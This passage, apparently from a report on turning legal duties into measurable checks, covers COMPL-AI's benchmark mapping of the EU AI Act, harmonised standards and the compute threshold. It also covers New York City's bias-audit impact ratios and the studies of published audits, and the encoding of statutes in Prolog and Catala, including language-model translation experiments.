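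Tao and colleagues recorded whether a tool covered an article, without establishing the legally correct answer for every output. Their coverage figures therefore show which articles the checkers do not cover, but a tool can cover an article and still get it wrong.

### From an article to a score

A benchmark tests a model directly instead of relying on the company's description of it. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) matched benchmarks for large language models to the Act. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness. For each principle, they drew technical requirements from the Act's articles, then assigned existing or new tests to each requirement. Every test gives a score from 0 to 1.

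| Provision | What the Act requires | What COMPL-AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | High-risk systems resist attempts to alter their use or outputs | How well a model withstands prompts designed to override its instructions |
| Article 13 | Deployers can interpret a high-risk system's output | Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models have a policy for complying with copyright law | Whether a model reproduces text from copyrighted books |
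| Article 50(1) | People are informed that they are interacting with an AI | How often a model denies being human when asked |

These tests are useful, but most don't measure whether a provider has met the duty. Testing whether a model recites novels, for example, doesn't show whether its provider has a copyright policy. For Article 13, suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. That 20-percentage-point gap is a good reason to distrust its confidence. But even if a model's confidence scores are reliable, a recruiter who sees that it rejected an applicant with 80% confidence still doesn't know why it did so. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence test misses parts of interpretability and chose it because existing methods for looking inside large models did not scale well enough.

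Article 50(1) is easy to follow all the way to a number. Guldimann and colleagues wrote 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some straightforward and some misleading, that ask the model whether it is human. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies it, so a model that does so in 71 scenarios scores:

71 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.96

The benchmark tests only the related requirement to disclose the system's nature when someone asks. In the invented log, the shop's helpdesk chatbot sent a message before any notice had appeared, but the customer never asked whether it was human. The model behind it might therefore still score 1.0. Conversely, a bank could use a model that scores 0.5 and still inform every customer in time by putting a clear notice at the start of every conversation.

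The test can't detect the notice because COMPL-AI evaluates a model in isolation, while Article 50(1) applies to the system that people use. The score also doesn't reflect whether it was obvious that the system was an AI. A company choosing a model would still benefit from knowing that one of the candidates sometimes claims to be human.

The score then almost disappears in the averages. COMPL-AI gives equal weight to the requirements under a principle and to the principles themselves. Transparency has four scored requirements and is one of five scored principles, so disclosure accounts for:

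1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

A model that claimed to be human in all 74 scenarios would therefore score only 0.05 lower overall than an otherwise identical model that always denied being human. In 2024 that was the difference between GPT-4 Turbo, which came first of 12 models with 0.84, and Llama 3-70B, which scored 0.79.

Guldimann and colleagues justify equal weights by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But legal duties are joined by "and", like the denying norms in the health-privacy formulas, so a provider can't make up for breaking one by doing well on another. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, but high scores for privacy and for social and environmental well-being helped raise its average to 0.72. The lowest score would fit the logic of the law better than the average.

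Some of the scores reflect the tests more than the models. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data, because the test did not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark for its text. The overall score excludes human oversight because Guldimann and colleagues decided that this principle concerns systems and organisations and imposes no technical requirement on a model. They also found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome).

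No model received full marks, but this doesn't mean that none fully complies with the Act. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and COMPL-AI has no pass mark, so someone still has to choose one. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) nevertheless reports that no model is fully compliant. Guldimann and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, though they also warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

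COMPL-AI was one of the two technical tools that Tao and colleagues examined. They found its logic easier to inspect than that of most checkers, but noted that it requires technical expertise and doesn't determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. They also counted it as covering Article 14, on human oversight. In the 2024 version, Guldimann and colleagues cite Article 14 only in support of the test that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A tool can therefore be credited with covering human oversight without testing whether people can oversee the system.

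### Standards with legal effect

A company can pass every COMPL-AI test and gain no legal protection. Under Article 40, following a harmonised standard is different. Such a standard is a technical document that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For provider p and requirement r, this is a defeasible rule:

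Follows(p, standard) ∧ Covers(standard, r) ⇒ Complies(p, r)

A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority can rebut this presumption by showing that the system breaks the Act. The provider can instead show in another way that it complies. But because of the presumption, many companies will in practice read the standard more closely than the article it covers.

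The Act's standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. In a 2024 case about toy safety, it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They responded by shortening the procedure. Normally, national members and other interested parties can comment on a draft during an "enquiry", and the members then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, as an exceptional measure, these standards can now skip the vote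 if the enquiry is positive, in which case the committee deals with the comments only in the next version. This saves time, but a draft could acquire legal effect before the committee has answered known objections to it.

The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. It gained legal effect in October, when the Commission published the reference to it. Late that month, the European Parliament listed it as the only harmonised standard for the Act, with the rest still in development.

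### A process or a measurement

EN 18286 turns a legal duty into a documented process. It mainly addresses Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents the result as verifiable processes.

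Suppose the provider of a CV-screening system has a procedure that requires a test before every release. An auditor can check that the procedure exists, that someone ran the test before the last five releases and that a manager signed the results. This is a faithful check of Article 17, because Article 17 requires procedures. It doesn't establish that the system ranks applicants well, since the provider could follow the procedure perfectly and record that the system performs badly. The presumption of conformity with Article 17 would not help the provider under Article 15, which is about the system's performance.

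Two of the drafts show how much a standard's testability depends on its subject. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. Article 9 defines risk management as a continuous process, so a standard on it will largely describe a process. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, is a better candidate for measurable criteria. A tester can feed a system 1,000 inputs and count how many of the required events appear in the log. The draft entered enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

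A common minimum accuracy is hard to justify because the appropriate level depends on what a system is for. One solution is to make each provider choose and defend a figure. Article 15(3) already requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a provider declares 92%, an auditor who repeats the test and finds 85% would expose a false claim, although the declared figure could still be too low. The Act doesn't prescribe a formula for bias either, whereas New York City does for hiring tools.

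Process standards have an advantage because they can require a provider to write down its reasons before it knows the results, so a regulator can later assess whether those reasons were good. However, auditors may check only that the reasons exist.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Because the documents it writes have legal effect, people outside the committee want to know who is on it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group objected that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish who sat on the committee and whose interests they represented. It also argued that large technology companies prevailed in the committee and that the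 minutes were not public.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). But the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so its outcome doesn't settle whether large companies dominate the drafting.

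There is a good case for involving companies that build AI systems, because they know which tests are feasible and a standard that nobody can implement protects no one. Consumers were also represented, through ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the companies bound by a standard have an interest in undemanding criteria. Unlike a derivatives trader, who may end up on either side of a clause, a provider of CV-screening software will not be among the applicants the software rejects.

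According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard and publishes the reference only if the standard accurately reflects the Act. This review is easier when a standard contains a definite criterion that a lawyer can compare with the article. If a standard only requires providers to set suitable criteria themselves, it can accurately reflect the word "appropriate" without clarifying it.

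### The Act's own number

For general-purpose models, legislators did write a number into the Act. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

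operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

Even here, an encoder has to read the rest of the law. The threshold applies to cumulative computation, which according to the Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the company used another 2 × 10^24 operations for those, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, but a program that reads only the records of the main training run would miss this.

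The presumption works against the provider, unlike the one for harmonised standards. A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this include the model's size, the quality of its data, its results on benchmarks and its number of users. They also include its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

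The compute threshold is easy to apply because a provider can estimate the figure before training begins, without waiting to see what the model can do. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. A company might also stop training just below the threshold. The Commission's discretion to designate models below the threshold reduces the benefit of doing this, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. The threshold therefore selects models for closer attention, and legislators left the difficult cases to judgement.

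Once a model passes through the filter, its provider has duties that are much harder to check. Under Article 55, the provider has to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. A provider can calculate that its model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but even if it follows the Code's advice on cybersecurity, it may still have to persuade the regulator that its protection was adequate.

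## New York City's bias audit formula for hiring tools

The formula for measuring bias in hiring tools comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the City Council passed that November, and from rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It places no duties on the companies that build the software.

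An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop or distribute the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. For employer e and tool t, the deadline is easy to write in temporal logic:

Uses(e, t) → ◆≤365 BiasAudit(t)

Before using the tool, the employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but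 under the rules the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

If a tool decides who moves forward, the auditor makes two calculations for each group:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

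The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The combinations matter, as an invented audit of 1,000 applicants shows. (A real audit has seven racial and ethnic categories.)

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 270 | 54% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 260 | 52% | 0.96 |
| White | 600 | 330 | 55% | 1.00 |
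| Black | 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.67 |

An auditor who compared rates only by sex and then only by race would find small differences. Black women do much worse than everyone else, but the average for women also includes the high rate for white women, and the average for Black candidates includes the high rate for Black men.

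When a group is small, chance can change its ratio a lot. In an example in the rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. For this reason, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio with one division.

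Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11. The ratio of scoring rates can also be undefined. If more than half the applicants get the top score, that score is the median, nobody scores above it, and the auditor has to divide zero by zero.

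### No passing mark

The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. In another example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer can post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

Many readers of these audits nevertheless look for 0.8, a threshold from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the invented audit, only Black women fall below that line, but the four-fifths guideline refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" without mentioning combinations.

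The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. An employer can still lose a discrimination case with a ratio of 0.85, and can defend a selection procedure with a ratio of 0.7 by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Federal support for this approach is disappearing. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. An employment lawyer told SHRM, the human resources association, that the opinion doesn't change the statute and that private plaintiffs can still sue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, has moved to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

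New York's formula doesn't depend on the guidelines, but its list of groups depends on another federal rule. Local Law 144 defines the groups as those that employers have to report to the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish these reports, and *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the collection. The city's law could mean the categories that existed when it passed, or those that employers must report at the time of the audit, and soon they may not have to report any. A programmer who types the categories into the program adopts the first reading. The city could remove the doubt by listing the groups itself.

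### Which tools count

Before any of this applies, someone has to decide whether the software is an "automated employment decision tool". The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the rules narrow that phrase to three cases:

Covered(t) = OnlyFactor(t) ∨ HeaviestFactor(t) ∨ OverrulesOthers(t)

A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. For example, a tool that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if an interview and a work sample count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

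Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence. An employer might give half the weight to a tool's score and half to whether the applicant has a degree. If every applicant has a degree, the score alone determines the ranking, even though it isn't weighted more than the degree.

The rules also require that a computer at least partly choose the inputs and their importance, so the law doesn't cover a filter whose criteria and weights a manager wrote by hand. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use the same software but have different duties because they organise their decisions differently. An applicant can't see how an employer organises its decisions, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion about its duties.

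### What employers posted

To test what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices.

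The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used a hiring tool, while others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered or hidden an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

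Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it, because a year of daily fines at the maximum rate comes to $547,500 and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

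In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer than it looks to the 9 in 386 from the smaller collection, because that figure counts individual ratios and a full audit has 23 of them: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

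Auditors didn't agree on the formula. An impact ratio divides by the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If a very small group has the highest rate, for example, an auditor who excludes it will divide by the second-highest rate instead. Some audits also reported selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table, which a short program could have caught.

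### How the city enforced it

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. City officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

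The department relied on complaints to find violations, but these often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never got to the department. Applicants also had little basis for complaining, since someone who sees no notice can't easily tell whether the employer owed them one.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would help determine whether a tool meets the law's definition, because an inspector could see how much a recruiter relies on a score instead of accepting the employer's description. The department also has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and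 advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### What goes into the calculation

Even an honest auditor can't calculate a reliable ratio from incomplete data. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked this information for some people. Several audits left out more people for this reason than they included.

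To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities. If x people have no recorded group, and all of them belong to group a, that group's selection rate lies between two limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The first example in the rules has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% and the ratio to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27, so Black applicants would be the most selected group.

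On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is a more plausible estimate of the uncertainty but still large.

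The rules normally require data from real use of the tool, but employers can pool their data. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants, even if it uses a much higher cut-off score than the other employers in the pool. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rules don't define this phrase, and statistical significance is a property of a result, not of an audit, so auditors have to decide what it means. Some used test data with scores from a random number generator. With enough people, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1.00, however the tool treats them.

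The choice of dates matters too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor can exclude particular periods as long as the summary discloses it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built at the audit firm Eticas to run the law's tests, and they list data reliability among the problems they met. The software can calculate the ratio between two rates, but someone still has to check whether those rates describe real applicants.

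### What the ratio leaves out

Even with perfect data, the ratio would miss some discrimination, because it covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case for $365,000 with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. A tool like that would still have impact ratios of 1.00 if it selected the same share of every sex and racial group. Age would be fairly easy to add to the formula, but disability would be harder because many applicants don't disclose a disability and disabilities differ greatly. A video-interview tool might work well for wheelchair users and badly for people who stammer, and a single ratio for "disabled applicants" could hide that difference.

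The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated hiring, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the basic question about any screening method under civil rights law. A tool that selected applicants by coin toss would have excellent impact ratios but be useless. A test of spoken Spanish for court interpreters might have a ratio of 0.4 and be entirely justified. Federal law lets the employer defend such a test with evidence, but the city's audit has no place for that evidence.

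Finally, the calculation starts with the people who applied. If an advertising system shows a job mainly to men, 900 men and 100 women might apply. A tool that selects 20% of each group gets a ratio of 1.00 and passes on 180 men and 20 women. The disparity arose in the advertising system, which the audit doesn't cover.

### Is the number still worth publishing?

There is a good case for prescribing a formula. Before the law, applicants and researchers rarely saw figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because the city had prescribed one calculation. They could also show how much the missing data mattered, because the rules require employers to disclose how many people the audit leaves out. If the law had instead required an "appropriate" level of fairness, or a benchmark score for the underlying model, they would have had much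 less to check.

Publication may also change what employers do. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That doesn't prove hiring became fairer, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

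The law's ratio can reassure people more than it should. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed", although the law has no passing mark and some of those audits lacked demographic data for most applicants. Employers with bad results also have the strongest reason not to publish them, so the applicants who most need a warning are unlikely to get one. These problems are serious, but most come from the law's scope and data rules, which the city can change while keeping the ratio. Both groups of researchers recommend a central public collection of audits, and Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it.

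Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would strengthen the law, but the city would first need to fix the definition of which tools the law covers. Otherwise an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could reduce the tool's official weight from 40% to a third, leave the software unchanged and stop publishing the ratio.

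## Statutes as programs, and language models that translate them

New York's rules prescribe one short formula for auditing hiring tools. Tax, benefit and nationality laws often contain a whole procedure for reaching an answer, spread over dozens of provisions that modify one another. Programmers have translated such laws into code by hand for decades, and language models can now write a first draft.

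### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the translation and the Prolog program that runs part of it. The group, which included the logician Robert Kowalski, chose the Act partly because it was too new to have any case law. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Simplified, section 1(1) becomes:

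x becomes a British citizen on date y
if x was born in the UK on date y
and y is on or after 1 January 1983
and a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK on date y

The program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts. In one example, the user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen the following January. The program prompts for facts about Peter and his father William, then answers that Peter was a citizen. The user can type "why" to see which rule led to a question and "how" to see the steps behind an answer.

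Some of the program's questions are hard to answer. One is whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which requires the user to apply a second statute. The British Nationality Act also contains vague terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues' simplest solution is to assume that such a condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". Where the Act lets a minister extend a time limit from twelve months to six years, they wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the minister decides to extend it.

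A provision on abandoned babies shows how a program can reverse a law's effect. Unless the contrary is shown, the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are, a program using negation as failure, which DAPRECO also uses, can't prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies citizenship to a baby the provision was meant to protect. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by counting the contrary as shown only if the user can identify both parents and neither qualifies.

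If the parents turn up years later and neither qualified, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, so it is unclear whether the child should lose citizenship.

Sadri also had to rewrite earlier rules to account for later sections. Under section 50, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47, a child could become legitimate if the parents later married. Someone could therefore gain a father, in the Act's sense, years after birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error, because there is no rigorous way to prove that the rules match the law.

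The program was a demonstration that the group never meant for official use. It ran about 150 of the roughly 500 rules for the complete Act.

### General rules and exceptions in Catala

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for laws that prescribe calculations, such as tax and benefit laws. These laws usually state a general rule first and modify it later. For example, section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from their taxable income. Later paragraphs cap the exclusion at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and deny the exclusion to anyone who used it in the previous two years.

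In Catala, the encoder copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes its code directly underneath, in the same order. The basic expression has this form:

⟨ exception 1, exception 2, … | condition : value ⟩

The program checks the exceptions first, and the number that apply determines the result.

| Exceptions that apply | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Not considered | The value of that exception |
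| Two or more | Not considered | A conflict, which stops the program |
| None | True | The general value |
| None | False | Empty (no value) |

Suppose an invented benefit law has three articles. Under Article 1, a household with at least one child receives €100 a month. Under Article 2, the amount is €50 if the household's yearly income exceeds €60,000. Under Article 3, the amount is €120 if the household lives overseas. A direct translation is:

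⟨ income > 60,000 : €50, overseas : €120 | children ≥ 1 : €100 ⟩

| Household | Children | Income | Overseas? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | €40,000 | No | €100 |
| B | 2 | €70,000 | No | €50 |
| C | 2 | €70,000 | Yes | Conflict |
| D | 0 | €40,000 | No | Empty |
| E | 0 | €70,000 | No | €50 |

Household C falls under both exceptions, and the law doesn't specify which one prevails. The household gets €120 if the encoder makes Article 3 an exception to Article 2, and €50 if the encoder does the opposite. In many programming languages, a chain of "if" statements would return whichever amount the programmer had listed first, and nobody would notice the choice. Catala makes the encoder choose, but the conflict may not appear until a well-paid family overseas applies.

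The translation has two mistakes, which show up in households D and E. D should get nothing, but the program returns "empty", which means it has no answer. Catala treats an unproven condition as false but has no default for amounts of money, so the encoder has to write that the benefit is otherwise €0. E has no children but still gets €50, because the program doesn't check the general condition once an exception applies. A human reader would assume that Article 2 covers only households already entitled to the benefit, but the encoder has to add that condition to both exceptions.

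### An error in French benefit software

Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to translate the whole calculation of French family benefits, which involves 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. On their test cases, the program gave the same results as the government's online simulator. They found an error only when they read the simulator's source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca. Under article L755-12, the income cap on family benefits does not apply to one-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's code omitted this exception, and the error was corrected after they reported it.

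The discovery is good evidence that translating a law paragraph by paragraph makes people read it carefully. The faulty code was in a simulator, so the discovery doesn't show that families received the wrong payments. None of the test cases had exposed the error, which also shows the limits of testing.

Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core steps of the Catala compiler, which translates Catala code into other programming languages, preserve the code's meaning. The proof doesn't show that the Catala code matches the law, so they rely on lawyers to check that. To test whether lawyers can, they gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction and part of the code for section 121, in which they had planted an error by reversing a "less than or equal to" sign. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly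 what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but it also means five students were ready to certify faulty code. The students were French and didn't know US tax law, so specialists would probably do better.

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the French tax authority was officially moving its income tax software to Mlang, a tool related to Catala. Researchers based Mlang on the authority's existing system and checked it against the authority's private tests. The move makes the software easier to maintain but preserves the authority's reading of the law, including any mistakes its tests don't catch. Catala's published code covers housing benefits, inheritance and income tax as well as family benefits, though a published translation has no official status of its own.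 The Catala handbook advises caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

### Language models as encoders

Translating law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of section 121. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger tested whether language models could do some of this work. They collected 591 French legal provisions that people had already translated into Catala and kept 89 for the test. For each provision, they gave the model the legal text and a list of the concepts and data types its code should use.

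The training data for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, probably contained no Catala. Without examples, the model produced valid syntax 2.2% of the time. With 16 examples of similar provisions, the figure rose to 88.8%, or 79 of the 89. The best smaller models, which the researchers trained on the collected translations, reached 93.3%.

Valid syntax means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. In the invented benefit law, "income > 60,000" and "income < 60,000" are both valid, but the second halves the benefit for the wrong families. Lorenzo and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the output resembled the human translation. One of their measures, CodeBLEU, combines similarity in wording, structure and how values pass between variables. GPT-4.1 scored 52.2% and the best trained model 61.2%.

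Similarity to a human translation is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness. One model wrote "on or before 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May". The two mean the same thing, but the model's score fell. If it had written "on or after 30 April", the code would have looked almost as similar but applied to the wrong dates. The researchers had some tests that run the code, but there were too few, and they worked only on complete programs.

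Their examples contain more serious errors. In one, the human translation applied a rule from 1 January to the end of September 2023, but the model extended it to the end of December. If a new rule starts in October, both apply for three months and Catala reports a conflict. If no new rule starts then, the program uses an outdated amount without warning. Several of the dates the models needed weren't in the text they received, so they made them up. In another example, the model left out an exception introduced by "except in the case of".

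Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that the code isn't good enough to use unchecked but could help a lawyer and programmer who work together. That seems reasonable, although the models' task was easier than a real project, where translation includes choosing the concepts, such as deciding what counts as a "household". Here, people had already chosen them.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) comes closer to testing what the code does. Its system, Synedrion, translates US tax rules into code using several models that play different roles in a software team. One role is metamorphic testing, which compares the results for related cases. For example, if two taxpayers differ only in income, the one who earns more should not normally owe less. A tester can check this without knowing what either should pay, but the comparison would not reveal a program that overcharges both.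 Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, Synedrion achieved a worst-case pass rate of 45%, compared with 9% to 15% for the larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

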